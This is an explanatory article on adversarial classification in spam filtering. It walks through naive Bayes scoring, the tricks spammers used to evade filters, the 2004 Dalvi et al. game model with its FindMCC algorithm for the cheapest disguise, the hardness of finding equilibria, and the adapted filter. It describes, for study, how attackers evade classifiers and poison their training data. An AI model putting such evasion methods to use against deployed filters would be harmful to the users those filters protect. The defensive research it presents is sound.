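# Spam filtering as a game against a spammer who pays to change his messages: cost-sensitive adversarial classification

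## Why does a spam filter need a model of the spammer?

A spam filter is a program that labels each incoming email as spam or legitimate. Statistical filters learn to do this from examples. Someone sorts a few thousand messages by hand, and the program counts which words appear in each group. This works as long as new messages resemble the sorted ones. Spammers have good reason to make theirs different, since they sell nothing through messages that never reach an inbox, and rewording a message is easy. Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers that receive some of their inputs from people who alter them to get the wrong label.

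In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer pays for every change he makes to a message. They knew of no earlier systematic treatment, although the same contest occurs in fraud detection, network intrusion detection and web page ranking. The spammers' tricks were attempts to change the score a filter gave a message, so following the game requires knowing how filters of that period calculated it.

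### How the filter scores a message

The filter works from features, which are measured properties of a message, usually whether a given word occurs in it. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tried filters with 50 to 700 such words, and picked the words whose presence or absence gave the most information about whether a message was spam.

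Nobody can estimate directly how often a particular combination of several hundred words occurs in spam, because almost every combination is new. The naive Bayes filter gets round this with an assumption: within spam, and within legitimate mail, each word occurs independently of the others. The assumption is plainly false ("mortgage" and "refinance" keep company), yet the filter performs well in spite of it. Under this assumption the evidence from the separate words multiplies, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

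log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here x is the message and xᵢ is the value of its i-th feature. The left side is the message's log-odds. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each feature then adds a term that is positive if its value is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

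Ling-Spam, the public test collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues assembled, holds 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, so the first term is −1.6 (in natural logarithms). The word frequencies that follow are invented. If "mortgage" occurs in 10% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, its presence adds 4.6. If "refinance" occurs in 5% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, its presence adds 3.9. If "meeting" occurs in 5% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, its absence adds 0.2. A message that contains "mortgage" and "refinance" but not "meeting" has log-odds of about 7.1, or odds of nearly 1,200 to one that it is spam.

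Whether those odds are high enough to block the message depends on what mistakes cost. For most users, as Graham (2002) wrote in *A Plan for Spam*, losing a legitimate email is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. Write U(a, b) for the filter's utility when its label is a and the truth is b, with + for spam and − for legitimate. Calling the message spam has the higher expected utility when

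U(+,+) P(+|x) + U(+,−) P(−|x) > U(−,+) P(+|x) + U(−,−) P(−|x)

and, provided that catching a spam is worth more than missing it, this rearranges to a threshold on the odds:

P(+|x) / P(−|x) > [U(−,−) − U(+,−)] / [U(+,+) − U(−,+)]

In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter 1 point for each correct label and −1 for each missed spam, and tried three penalties for blocking a legitimate message.

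| Utility of blocking a legitimate message | Threshold on the odds | Threshold on the log-odds | Same threshold as a probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.846 |
| −100 | 50.5 | 3.9 | 0.981 |
| −1000 | 500.5 | 6.2 | 0.998 |

Androutsopoulos and colleagues used a simpler version, in which blocking a legitimate message counts as λ times as bad as missing a spam, and the filter blocks a message when the odds that it is spam exceed λ. They set λ to 999 for a filter that deletes what it blocks. At that setting, the filter beat having no filter only when it used exactly 300 words, where it blocked no legitimate mail and caught about 63% of the spam. With other numbers of words, one wrongly blocked message was enough to cancel the benefit, and they judged the filter too risky for outright deletion.

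Raising the threshold to protect legitimate mail also reduces how much a spammer has to change to get a message through. The invented message above scores 7.1, so it counts as spam under all three penalties. Adding the word "meeting" lowers its score to 5.5, which is still spam at a threshold of 3.9 but passes at 6.2.

### What spammers were doing by 2004

In 2004, most email was spam. The filtering company MessageLabs put the monthly average at 73% of email, up from 40% in 2003, according to Pew Research Center's *Email users get more spam, but the harmful impact of unsolicited messages*. Brightmail, a competitor, put the share at about two thirds, and Pew reported that this figure was level over roughly the last five months of 2004.

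Graham (2003) pointed out in *So Far, So Good* that spammers can get past a filter that adds up evidence from words only by adding innocent words or using fewer suspicious ones. Spammers were trying both. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, collected examples of disguised suspicious words, such as "v.ia.g.ra" and "Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee", and of words split by invisible HTML comments, so that the reader saw "Click here" and the filter received fragments. Some spammers also padded messages with common English words or nonsense, laid out so that the recipient would hardly notice, while others pasted in passages from books and news stories.

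The programmer John Graham-Cumming examined 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found simple typographical tricks, such as asterisks or spaces between letters, in about 20% of them and disguised web addresses in about 10%. Spammers seem to have been adding more tricks to each message. An attendee's notes on a 2004 talk by Geoff Hulten of Microsoft, available on an Apache wiki, give an average of 1.33 tricks per spam in 2003 and 1.73 a year later, though such notes are weak evidence for exact figures.

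Accounts differed on how well these tricks worked. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that spammers had soon learned to fool naive Bayes filters. A year earlier, Graham had reported that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam and that the disguises mostly backfired. In his mail, the word "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had one of 0.9998, because legitimate senders don't spell it with a numeral. Adding random dictionary words did little to help spammers, because most of those words had never appeared in his mail and so the filter treated them as roughly neutral.

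Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added between 10 and 400 random words to one very short spam that two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, had both caught. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of words. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse, and its results depended heavily on which words were added. With 100 words from a dictionary, it labelled none of the 1,000 messages legitimate and 978 unsure. With 100 words from a list of common English words, it labelled 943 legitimate. Adding the original spam to its training data reduced that number only to 735.

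One spam and two filters are too small a sample to settle much. The vendors' opinions don't settle it either. In Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming observed that companies selling non-Bayesian filters said that adding words to spam worked, while people with Bayesian filters said that it didn't. Most likely, crude tricks failed against a filter that one person trained on his own mail, and better-chosen words could beat some filters. "Soon learned to fool them" therefore overstates what happened in Graham's inbox. But the case for modelling the spammer doesn't depend on every trick having worked.

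### Data that change because of the filter

The obvious alternative to modeling the spammer is to retrain the filter on recent spam, so that its word counts reflect the changes. Graham's case for Bayesian filters rested largely on retraining, and the figures for "V1agra" show a case where it worked.

Machine learning already had methods for concept drift, the problem of data that change over time. These methods give recent examples more weight or discard old ones, and they can handle much of the change in spam. Fawcett showed that words like "nigeria" and "beneficiary" surged in one week of 2002 with a wave of advance-fee frauds, and that "christmas" surged late in the year. In April 2003 a flood of spam advertised playing cards with the faces of wanted Iraqis, and within months few of its distinctive words still had much predictive value. None of these changes had anything to do with filters,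 and the card sellers would have written about playing cards whether or not recipients used them.

Fawcett listed the arms race between spammers and filters as a separate cause of drift. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that drift-tracking learners let the source of the data change over time, but "they do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself." Spam written to evade a filter depends on which filter is running, so installing a better one changes the spam. The new filter's score on last month's messages therefore overstates how well it will do on next month's. A learner that only tracks the change adapts to each new disguise after some of the disguised messages have already got through.

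The change is also one-sided, which a general theory of drift leaves out. The spammer can rewrite his own messages but not legitimate ones, so only the distribution of spam shifts in response to the filter, and it shifts towards whatever the filter currently accepts.

Retraining works best when a disguise leaves a mark that legitimate mail never carries, such as the numeral in "V1agra". It works less well when the spammer pads his messages with ordinary words, because training on padded spam makes those words look more suspicious, and legitimate messages are full of them. Wittel and Wu said this effect on legitimate mail still needed study. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) later showed that an attacker can cause it on purpose by putting messages stuffed with a whole dictionary into the training data of SpamBayes. A small percentage of such messages made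 the filter misclassify much of the legitimate mail.

Graham wrote in 2002 that anyone with a plan for filtering spam should be able to say how well spammers could get past it if they knew exactly how it worked. To answer that, we have to say what a spammer can change and what he would give up by changing it, so retraining the filter is not enough.

### Costs on both sides, and the terms of the game

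"Cost-sensitive" has two meanings here, and both matter in filtering spam. In ordinary machine learning, a cost-sensitive classifier takes account of the unequal costs of its errors, as the threshold above does by counting a blocked legitimate message as ten or a thousand times worse than a missed spam. The second cost, called the change cost below, is what the spammer pays, in money or lost sales, to turn one message into another. Raising the penalty for blocking legitimate mail moves the filter's threshold, while raising the change cost makes it more expensive for the spammer to get under the same threshold.

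Sending an email costs a spammer almost nothing, but Graham's figures suggest that changing its wording can cost him sales. At best about 15 recipients in a million responded to a spam, against 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue, so the business depended on very few sales, and a duller pitch would lose some of them. Some pitches are also hard to make without words typical of spam. In Graham's filter, "refinance" had a spam probability of 0.9612, "lenders" 0.9862 and "mortgage" 0.9995, and a seller of mortgages can hardly leave out all three. Wittel and Wu likewise expected spammers to adopt a new method only if the gain seemed greater than the effort.

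Game theory has terms for situations in which both sides have costs and each responds to the other. A player's best response is the move that gains him the most, given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing his strategy alone. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move first and the other sees it before responding, so the first player has to choose with that response in mind. Huang and colleagues use the same order in their game, where the defender picks a learning algorithm and then the attacker, who may know which one, picks his attack.

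Much of the later work on altered inputs, especially on images, limits the size of a change instead of putting a price on it. Size is usually measured by an Lp distance. Suppose the features are counts of the words "free", "offer" and "meeting", and a spammer changes a message's counts from (5, 2, 0) to (2, 2, 4). The counts have changed by −3, 0 and 4.

- The L0 distance is the number of features changed: 2.
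- The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change: 4.

An Lp norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, epsilon, of the original. With epsilon at 5, the altered message lies inside the L2 ball but outside the L1 ball. Whether such a ball is a special kind of change cost depends on how one writes the costs.

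Adversarial training means training a classifier on altered versions of the training examples instead of the originals. At each step, the training program searches for the permitted change to an example, often within a norm ball, that most increases the current classifier's loss, and then adjusts the classifier to label the altered example correctly.

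## How does the spammer decide what to change?

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, the filter and the spammer each choose a function. The filter's function, C, gives every message x a label C(x), either spam (+) or legitimate (−). The spammer's function, A, turns every spam message x into the version A(x) that he sends. He can't alter legitimate messages, so for those A(x) = x.

### Costs and payoffs

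For the filter, Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i, and U_C(a, b) is the utility, written U(a, b) in the threshold formula above. This utility is positive for correct labels and negative for mistakes.

Checking an email for a word takes almost no computation, so Vᵢ matters little in spam filtering. It matters more in counter-terrorism, where measuring a feature can require many staff and expensive equipment. A classifier there may do better to skip some features. Finding the best subset to measure can require searching exponentially many subsets, so Dalvi and colleagues used a shortcut that adds features one at a time as long as the filter's expected utility improves.

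The spammer also has two sets of numbers. Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) is what he pays to change feature i from its present value xᵢ to x′ᵢ, and leaving a feature alone costs nothing. The change cost of the whole message is the sum over its features:

W(x, x′) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

U_A(a, b) is the spammer's utility when the filter gives label a to a message of class b. It is positive for spam that gets through, negative for spam that the filter catches, and zero for legitimate mail, whatever its label.

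The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual changes, so the cost of one change never depends on the others. Deleting "mortgage" costs the same whether or not "refinance" stays in the message, even though a mortgage advertisement without either word might sell nothing. The calculations below rely on this simplification.

Each side wants to maximise its expected utility:

Filter: Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

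Spammer: Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The outer sums run over all messages x and both true classes y, and P(x, y) is the probability of each combination before the spammer alters any messages. The inner sum in the filter's formula covers only the features the filter measures. Both formulas contain C(A(x)), the label the filter gives the altered message, so neither side can work out its payoff without knowing the other's function.

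The game is not zero-sum, because one side's loss isn't always an equal gain for the other. Blocking a legitimate message hurts the filter's users but doesn't change the spammer's payoff, and the money he spends disguising his messages doesn't go to the filter's users.

### What the spammer knows and believes

Dalvi and colleagues derived the spammer's move from two assumptions. The first is complete information, meaning that both sides know all the costs and utilities. The spammer also knows which features the trained filter measures and its estimates of how common spam is and how often each word occurs in each class. They acknowledged that this is unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess at the other's numbers. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) rejects the assumption as unrealistic for security problems.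 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped it and studied an attacker who has to learn about the classifier.

To disguise a message, the spammer needs only part of the information that the first assumption gives him: the filter's threshold, the log-odds that each feature contributes, and his own costs and utilities. The filter's utilities affect him only by setting the threshold, and its measurement costs affect him only by determining which features it ignores. He never changes a feature that the filter doesn't measure.

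The second assumption is that the spammer expects to face the ordinary naive Bayes filter, trained as if nobody would react to it. He can then treat the filter as fixed, so finding a disguise is an ordinary optimisation problem. Otherwise, he would have to predict how the filter's designer will respond to his disguise, work out his own response to that, and so on without end. The disguise may fail if the designer has anticipated it.

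### When a disguise is worth its price

Once the filter is fixed, the spammer can choose the changes to each message separately, because changing one has no effect on the payoff from another. His best choice therefore doesn't depend on the probabilities P(x, y), so he doesn't need to know how common any of his messages are.

If the filter already lets a message through, he leaves it alone. If the filter catches message x, sending it unchanged brings him U_A(+,+). Altering it to a version that the filter still catches brings the same utility minus the cost of the changes, so he never does better that way. Altering it to a version x′ that passes brings U_A(−,+) − W(x, x′), which is more than he gets from the original whenever

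W(x, x′) < U_A(−,+) − U_A(+,+)

The right-hand side is the gain. It is the same for every version that passes, so the spammer wants the cheapest one, the minimum-cost camouflage, written MCC(x). His best response to the filter is

A(x) = MCC(x), if the filter labels x spam and W(x, MCC(x)) is less than the gain

A(x) = x, otherwise

When every disguise costs more than the gain, the spammer sends the original message anyway, because sending costs nothing in this model, and the filter catches it. When the cheapest disguise costs exactly the gain, he is indifferent, and under the rule he changes nothing. Dalvi and colleagues were not quite consistent about this. In their experiments the gain was 20, and in two of the three set-ups each word change cost 1. They wrote that this allowed 20 changes, but under their own rule the spammer makes at most 19.

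A single gain for all spam suits a seller who earns about the same from any message that arrives, but it fits fraud less well. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) gave the example that a fraudulent payment of $2,000 can be worth far more to the fraudster than one of $200. They let the gain depend on the altered input, and their attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost reaches a chosen margin. If all versions of an input have the same gain, the attacker in effect has a budget for that input equal to the gain minus the margin. Their attacker accepts any version within the budget that gets through, whereas the spammer of 2004 looks for the one with the lowest cost.

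### The cheapest way to close the gap

To find the minimum-cost camouflage, the spammer needs to know how much each change lowers the message's log-odds. This reduction is the feature's contribution before the change minus its contribution after. The invented mortgage message above had log-odds of 7.1, so at a threshold of 3.9 the spammer has to lower them by at least 3.2, which is the message's gap.

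Adding "meeting" lowers the log-odds by only 1.6. Deleting "refinance" lowers them by about 4.0, of which 3.9 comes from removing the word and the rest from its absence, which is very slight evidence that the mail is legitimate. Deleting "mortgage" lowers them by 4.7. Either deletion alone is enough to get the message past the filter, so the spammer's choice between them depends on how much losing each word would cost him in sales.

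With hundreds of features, he has to compare combinations of changes. Write Δᵢᵥ for the reduction from changing feature i to value v. Let the variable δᵢᵥ be 1 if he makes that change and 0 if he doesn't. His problem is then:

minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) · δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ Δᵢᵥ · δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x)

and Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for every feature i, with every δᵢᵥ equal to 0 or 1

The first line is the total cost. The second requires the reductions to cover the gap, and the third prevents the spammer from giving one feature two values at once. This is an integer linear program because the objective and the constraints are sums and the variables take only whole values. The first line is a sum because the model adds up the costs, and the second is because naive Bayes adds up the evidence.

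Suppose a message has a gap of 3.0 and the spammer can make three changes. Change *a* lowers the log-odds by 2.0 at a cost of 1.0, *b* lowers them by 1.5 at a cost of 1.2, and *c* lowers them by 3.2 at a cost of 2.0.

| Changes made | Total reduction | Total cost | Does the message pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.0 | no |
| b | 1.5 | 1.2 | no |
| c | 3.2 | 2.0 | yes |
| a and b | 3.5 | 2.2 | yes |
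| a and c | 5.2 | 3.0 | yes |
| b and c | 4.7 | 3.2 | yes |
| a, b and c | 6.7 | 4.2 | yes |

The minimum-cost camouflage is change c alone, which costs 2.0. If the spammer gains 5 from getting the message through, he makes change c, for a net gain of 3.0. If he gains only 1.5, he changes nothing, because the change would cost 0.5 more than he gains.

The spammer can overspend if he ranks the changes by reduction per unit of cost and works down the list until the message passes. The ratios are 2.0 for a, 1.6 for c and 1.25 for b, so he would choose a and then c, at a total cost of 3.0, although c alone would be enough at a cost of 2.0. He could also give up too early. With a gain of 2.5, he would conclude that no disguise was worth sending, when c alone would leave him 0.5 ahead.

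Checking afterwards for unnecessary changes would correct the shortcut's mistake here, since the spammer doesn't need a once he has made change c. That check doesn't always help. If b lowered the log-odds by 1.9 at a cost of 1.1, the ranking would pick a and then b, at a total cost of 2.1. He couldn't drop either, yet c alone would still be cheaper.

When features are yes-or-no, the shortcut overspends by at most the price of the last change it adds. It therefore does badly when the disguise consists of a few expensive changes, as here, but overspends little when it consists of many cheap ones. If all changes cost the same, taking the largest reductions first gives the exact answer. Dalvi and colleagues used this method for their simplest set-up, in which the spammer could only add words and every word cost the same.

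### Why the problem is as hard as packing a knapsack

In the 0–1 knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The spammer's problem looks like the reverse, since he wants the lowest-cost set of changes that reaches a target. *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018) calls this version knapsack cover, and others call it the minimum knapsack problem.

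Packing the most valuable load within a weight limit is the same as leaving behind the least valuable set of items whose removal brings the rest within the limit. To turn a knapsack problem into a spam problem, we create one yes-or-no feature per item. The reduction from changing the feature is the item's weight, the change cost is the item's value, and the gap is the total weight of all items minus the limit. The features the spammer changes are the items left behind, so any method that always finds the minimum-cost camouflage would also solve every knapsack problem.

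We can check this against the example. The three reductions add up to 6.7 and the gap is 3.0, so the spammer can leave unchanged any features whose reductions total no more than 3.7. The reductions for a and b total 3.5, and leaving both unchanged saves him 2.2, the most he can save within that limit, so he changes only c.

The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But it is only weakly NP-hard, which means the difficulty comes from numbers with many digits. A simple method solves the problem quickly when the numbers are small and whole. Bentz and Le Bodic (2016), in *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"*, noted that this also holds for the minimum version, because the two versions are equivalent for exact solutions.

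### FindMCC

Dalvi and colleagues made the numbers small by rounding the log-odds to multiples of a fixed step. They could then use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the answers. Their procedure, FindMCC(i, w), returns the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by w steps using only the first i features, along with the changes that achieve it. It works as follows:

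1. If w is zero or less, the gap is already closed, and the cost is 0.
2. If w is positive and no features remain, the gap can't be closed, and the cost is infinite.
3. Otherwise, try every value of feature i that doesn't raise the log-odds, including its present value. For each, add the price of that change to the result of FindMCC(i − 1, w − the reduction it gives), and keep the cheapest total.

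In the example, with steps of 0.1, the gap is 30 steps, and changing a, b and c reduces it by 20, 15 and 32 steps respectively. The features are numbered in the order a, b, c, so the search starts with FindMCC(3, 30), which has two branches. Changing c costs 2.0 and reduces the gap to −2, so that branch needs no other changes and its total cost is 2.0. Leaving c alone leads to FindMCC(2, 30), which must close the gap with a and b.

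That branch divides again. Without b, only change a remains, and it can cover only 20 of the 30 steps, so the cost is infinite. With b, which costs 1.2, there are 15 steps left, and a covers them for another 1.0. The second branch costs 2.2 in total, so FindMCC returns the result of the first branch, change c, which costs 2.0. The spammer then compares this cost with his gain.

Storing the answers saves work because different combinations of changes often leave the same gap to cover. For each feature, the remaining gap can take at most as many positive values as the original gap had steps, so the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the total number of values that all the features can take. With 300 yes-or-no features, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations of changes. But a gap of 3.0 in steps of 0.01 has only 300 steps, and the features have 600 values between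 them, so FindMCC needs at most about 180,000 comparisons.

Dalvi and colleagues called this running time pseudo-linear. It is linear in the number of steps, but each extra decimal place of precision multiplies that number by ten. In the experiments, the search took around half a second per email when longer words cost more to add.

Rounding also makes the answer approximate. If rounding overstates some reductions, FindMCC can return a disguise that doesn't quite close the gap. If the spammer rounds the reductions down and the gap up, any disguise FindMCC returns will pass, but he may miss a slightly cheaper one.

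Bentz and Le Bodic avoided that risk for the minimum knapsack problem by rounding the costs and leaving the constraint exact. For yes-or-no features, their method always finds a disguise that passes the filter, at a cost of at most 1 + ε times the minimum for any chosen ε above zero. Its running time grows as the cube of the number of features divided by ε.

### Skipping hopeless messages

A message with a very large gap takes longest to search, and it is also the kind for which the spammer is most likely to find that no disguise is worth sending. Lemma 4.1 in the 2004 paper identifies many such messages without a search. Let r be the highest reduction per unit of cost that any single change offers. The lemma states that the spammer changes nothing if

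r < gap(x) / gain

No combination of changes can have a better ratio than the best single change. A disguise that costs k therefore lowers the log-odds by at most r × k, so closing the gap costs at least gap(x) / r. When the inequality holds, this minimum cost exceeds the gain.

In the example, r is 2.0, so every disguise costs at least 1.5. With a gain of 1.4, the gap divided by the gain is 2.14, which is more than r, so the lemma rules out a disguise without a search. With a gain of 1.5, the quotient is exactly 2.0. The lemma requires it to be strictly greater than r, so the spammer has to run FindMCC to learn that the cheapest disguise costs 2.0. The lemma could safely include equality, because the spammer only sends a disguise that costs less than the gain. Even then, for gains above 1.5 and up to 2.0, he would still have to run FindMCC and would find no disguise worth sending.

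Dalvi and colleagues gave a second rule for cases where many changes cost the same. If two changes to the same feature have the same cost, the spammer only needs to consider the one that reduces the gap more. For yes-or-no features, he can also rank all changes of a given cost by how much they reduce the gap, and consider only as many from the top as it takes to close it.

These methods rely on a classifier that adds up its evidence. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) describes a more general approach, which treats the possible versions of an input as points in a network. Each permitted change links two points, with its cost as the length of the link, and the attacker looks for the shortest route from the original to a version that the classifier accepts. He can use A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm that first explores the route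 with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first accepted version that the search reaches is the cheapest. For naive Bayes, the remaining gap divided by r would be such an estimate. For other classifiers, the attacker needs a measure of how far an input is from the classifier's boundary, which can take a lot of computation.

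### Why the authors did not look for an equilibrium

FindMCC gives the spammer's best response to a particular filter. A game theorist would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which the filter is also a best response to the spammer. Dalvi and colleagues decided against this mainly because there are so many strategies.

With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible messages. A filter can label each one spam or legitimate, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters. The spammer has even more strategies, because he can turn each message into any of the 2ⁿ.

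| Features | Possible messages | Possible filters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

The number of possible filters is doubly exponential in the number of features, and real spam filters use hundreds of features. For games that are not zero-sum, the best general algorithms that Dalvi and colleagues knew of take time exponential in the number of strategies in the worst case, so their running time is triply exponential in the number of features. They also considered correlated equilibria, in which a mediator suggests a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring the suggestion. Algorithms can find these in time polynomial in the number of strategies, but that is still doubly exponential in the number of features.

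Later results made a fast general method look less likely. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for general games, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two-player games. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, for the same kind of reason that every finite game has an equilibrium, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of them. Zero-sum games, by contrast, can be solved in polynomial time.

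Even an approximate equilibrium can be slow to find. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that, under a plausible assumption about PPAD, there is a level of accuracy at which the time needed for a game with N strategies per player grows roughly like N to the power log N. These results hardly matter for spam filtering, where there are 10³⁰⁸ filters and even an algorithm that needed only one step per filter would be too slow.

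Even with a huge number of strategies, an equilibrium may not be hard to find, because a game's structure can make most of them irrelevant. Dalvi and colleagues found one such case, a version of the game with only two possible costs. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found another in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. Their attacker picks any combination of features from a finite set, earns a reward that depends on his choice, and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects him. He keeps the reward even if he is detected, like the maker of a malicious app who earns money before the store removes it.

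Dritsoula and colleagues showed that this game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game and gave an efficient way to compute all its equilibria. The defender has to choose at random among classifiers, but she only needs those that flag every attack whose reward exceeds some threshold. The number of useful thresholds is at most the number of different rewards plus one, so she can ignore nearly all the possible classifiers. With n yes-or-no features, the attacker may still have 2ⁿ combinations to choose from.

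This result doesn't solve the 2004 game, because Dritsoula and colleagues' attacker has no original message to preserve, and so his payoff doesn't include the cost W(x, x′) of turning one message into another. It does show that the number of strategies rules out only a direct search through all of them, so the spam game may still have a shortcut of its own. Dalvi and colleagues left open whether equilibria exist in general and what form they take.

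They also doubted that an equilibrium would be much use in practice. Computing one would require exact knowledge of the probability of every possible message, which neither side has. An equilibrium strategy assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which they considered "highly unrealistic" here. Standard theory doesn't cover what to do when he doesn't play optimally.

They replaced the search for an equilibrium with a sequence of moves that they thought was closer to practice. The designer first trains the filter as if nobody would tamper with the mail. The spammer then sends his minimum-cost disguises against that filter, and the designer builds the best filter for detecting them. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* calls this scheme "forward myopic" because each side responds to the opponent's last move without planning for the next. Dritsoula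 and colleagues objected that each player adapts only once.

The exchange could continue, but it is not guaranteed to settle down. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied models whose use changes the data they have to predict, including spam filters. If the data react weakly enough to the model, repeated retraining leads to a stable point, where retraining on the resulting data no longer changes the model. They proved that once the reaction is even slightly stronger than this limit, finding such a point to sufficient accuracy is PPAD-complete, even with a simple quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

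Their hardness results concern the worst cases, and the guarantee for weak reactions requires the data to shift gradually as the model changes. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 paper can react abruptly, because a slight rise in the filter's threshold can let through a message he previously had to disguise. The paper concentrated on a single round, in which the spammer responds to the original filter and the filter's designer then responds once.

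## How does the filter answer, and how well did it work?

The spammer's disguises change only one quantity in the filter's calculation: P(x′ | +), the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′. P(+), P(−) and P(x′ | −) keep the values that the filter learned in training, because the spammer can't alter legitimate mail and disguising a message doesn't change how much spam he sends. Dalvi and colleagues worked out how to correct P(x′ | +) and built a filter that uses the correction, called the adapted filter below. The old filter is the naive Bayes filter that the spammer set out to beat.

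### Working back from the message that arrives

A spam message can arrive as x′ because the spammer wrote x′ and left it alone, or because he wrote something else and x′ is its disguise. Writing P_A for probabilities after his changes:

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every original x with A(x) = x′

The spammer follows a fixed rule, so each original message either turns into x′ or doesn't, and the sum includes the full probability of each one that does. Which originals those are depends on how the old filter labels x′.

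- If the old filter passes x′, the sum contains x′ itself and every spam message whose minimum-cost camouflage is x′, provided that the disguise costs less than the gain.
- If the old filter catches x′ and every disguise for it costs at least the gain, the sum contains only x′. Its spam probability is the same as before, and the adapted filter catches it too.
- If the old filter catches x′ and an affordable disguise exists, the sum is empty. A spammer who had written x′ would have disguised it, and he never disguises a message as one that the filter catches. The spam probability is zero, so the adapted filter lets x′ through.

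The derivation adds three assumptions to those used for the spammer's move: the spammer follows his best response exactly, the training data contain no disguised spam, and the change costs obey the triangle inequality, meaning that changing a feature directly from one value to another never costs more than going through a third value.

The adapted filter then compares two expected utilities, leaving out a common factor:

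U(+ | x′) = P(+) P_A(x′ | +) · U_C(+,+) + P(−) P(x′ | −) · U_C(+,−)

U(− | x′) = P(+) P_A(x′ | +) · U_C(−,+) + P(−) P(x′ | −) · U_C(−,−)

The filter blocks a message if the expected utility of blocking it is higher than that of letting it through. Algorithm 3, as Dalvi and colleagues printed it, ends its first line with U_C(−,+), the utility of missing a spam, where the definition of expected utility requires U_C(+,−), the utility of blocking a legitimate message. In a filter programmed from the printed version, the penalty for blocking legitimate mail would have no effect. With the utilities from the 2004 experiments, that filter would block any message more likely than not to be spam, whether the penalty was 10 or 1,000. The adapted filter's published results do change with the penalty, much as the old filter's do, so the error is probably only in the printed algorithm.

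### Eight versions of one message

In the earlier example, message x had a gap of 3.0 and three possible changes. Change *a* lowers the log-odds by 2.0 at a cost of 1.0, *b* by 1.5 at a cost of 1.2, and *c* by 3.2 at a cost of 2.0. Suppose the gain is 5, spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The filter then blocks a message when it is more probable among spam than among legitimate mail.

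The original x has probability 0.01 among spam and 0.0005 among legitimate mail, which gives odds of 20 to 1 and log-odds of 3.0. If each change doubles a message's probability among legitimate mail, the reductions in log-odds determine all the other numbers.

| Changes made to x | Log-odds | Old filter's label | Spam that arrives in this form | Corrected probability among spam | Probability among legitimate mail | Adapted filter's label |
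|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.0 | spam | none | 0 | 0.0005 | legitimate |
| a | 1.0 | spam | none | 0 | 0.001 | legitimate |
| b | 1.5 | spam | none | 0 | 0.001 | legitimate |
| c | −0.2 | legitimate | this version and x | 0.01082 | 0.001 | spam |
| a and b | −0.5 | legitimate | this version, x with a, x with b | 0.0084 | 0.002 | spam |
| a and c | −2.2 | legitimate | this version | 0.0002 | 0.002 | legitimate |
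| b and c | −1.7 | legitimate | this version | 0.0004 | 0.002 | legitimate |
| a, b and c | −3.7 | legitimate | this version | 0.0001 | 0.004 | legitimate |

The cheapest disguise for x is change c. The old filter lets the disguised message through because its probability is lower among spam (0.00082) than among legitimate mail (0.001). The adapted filter adds x's 0.01 to the spam probability, which raises it to 0.01082, and blocks the message because this exceeds 0.001.

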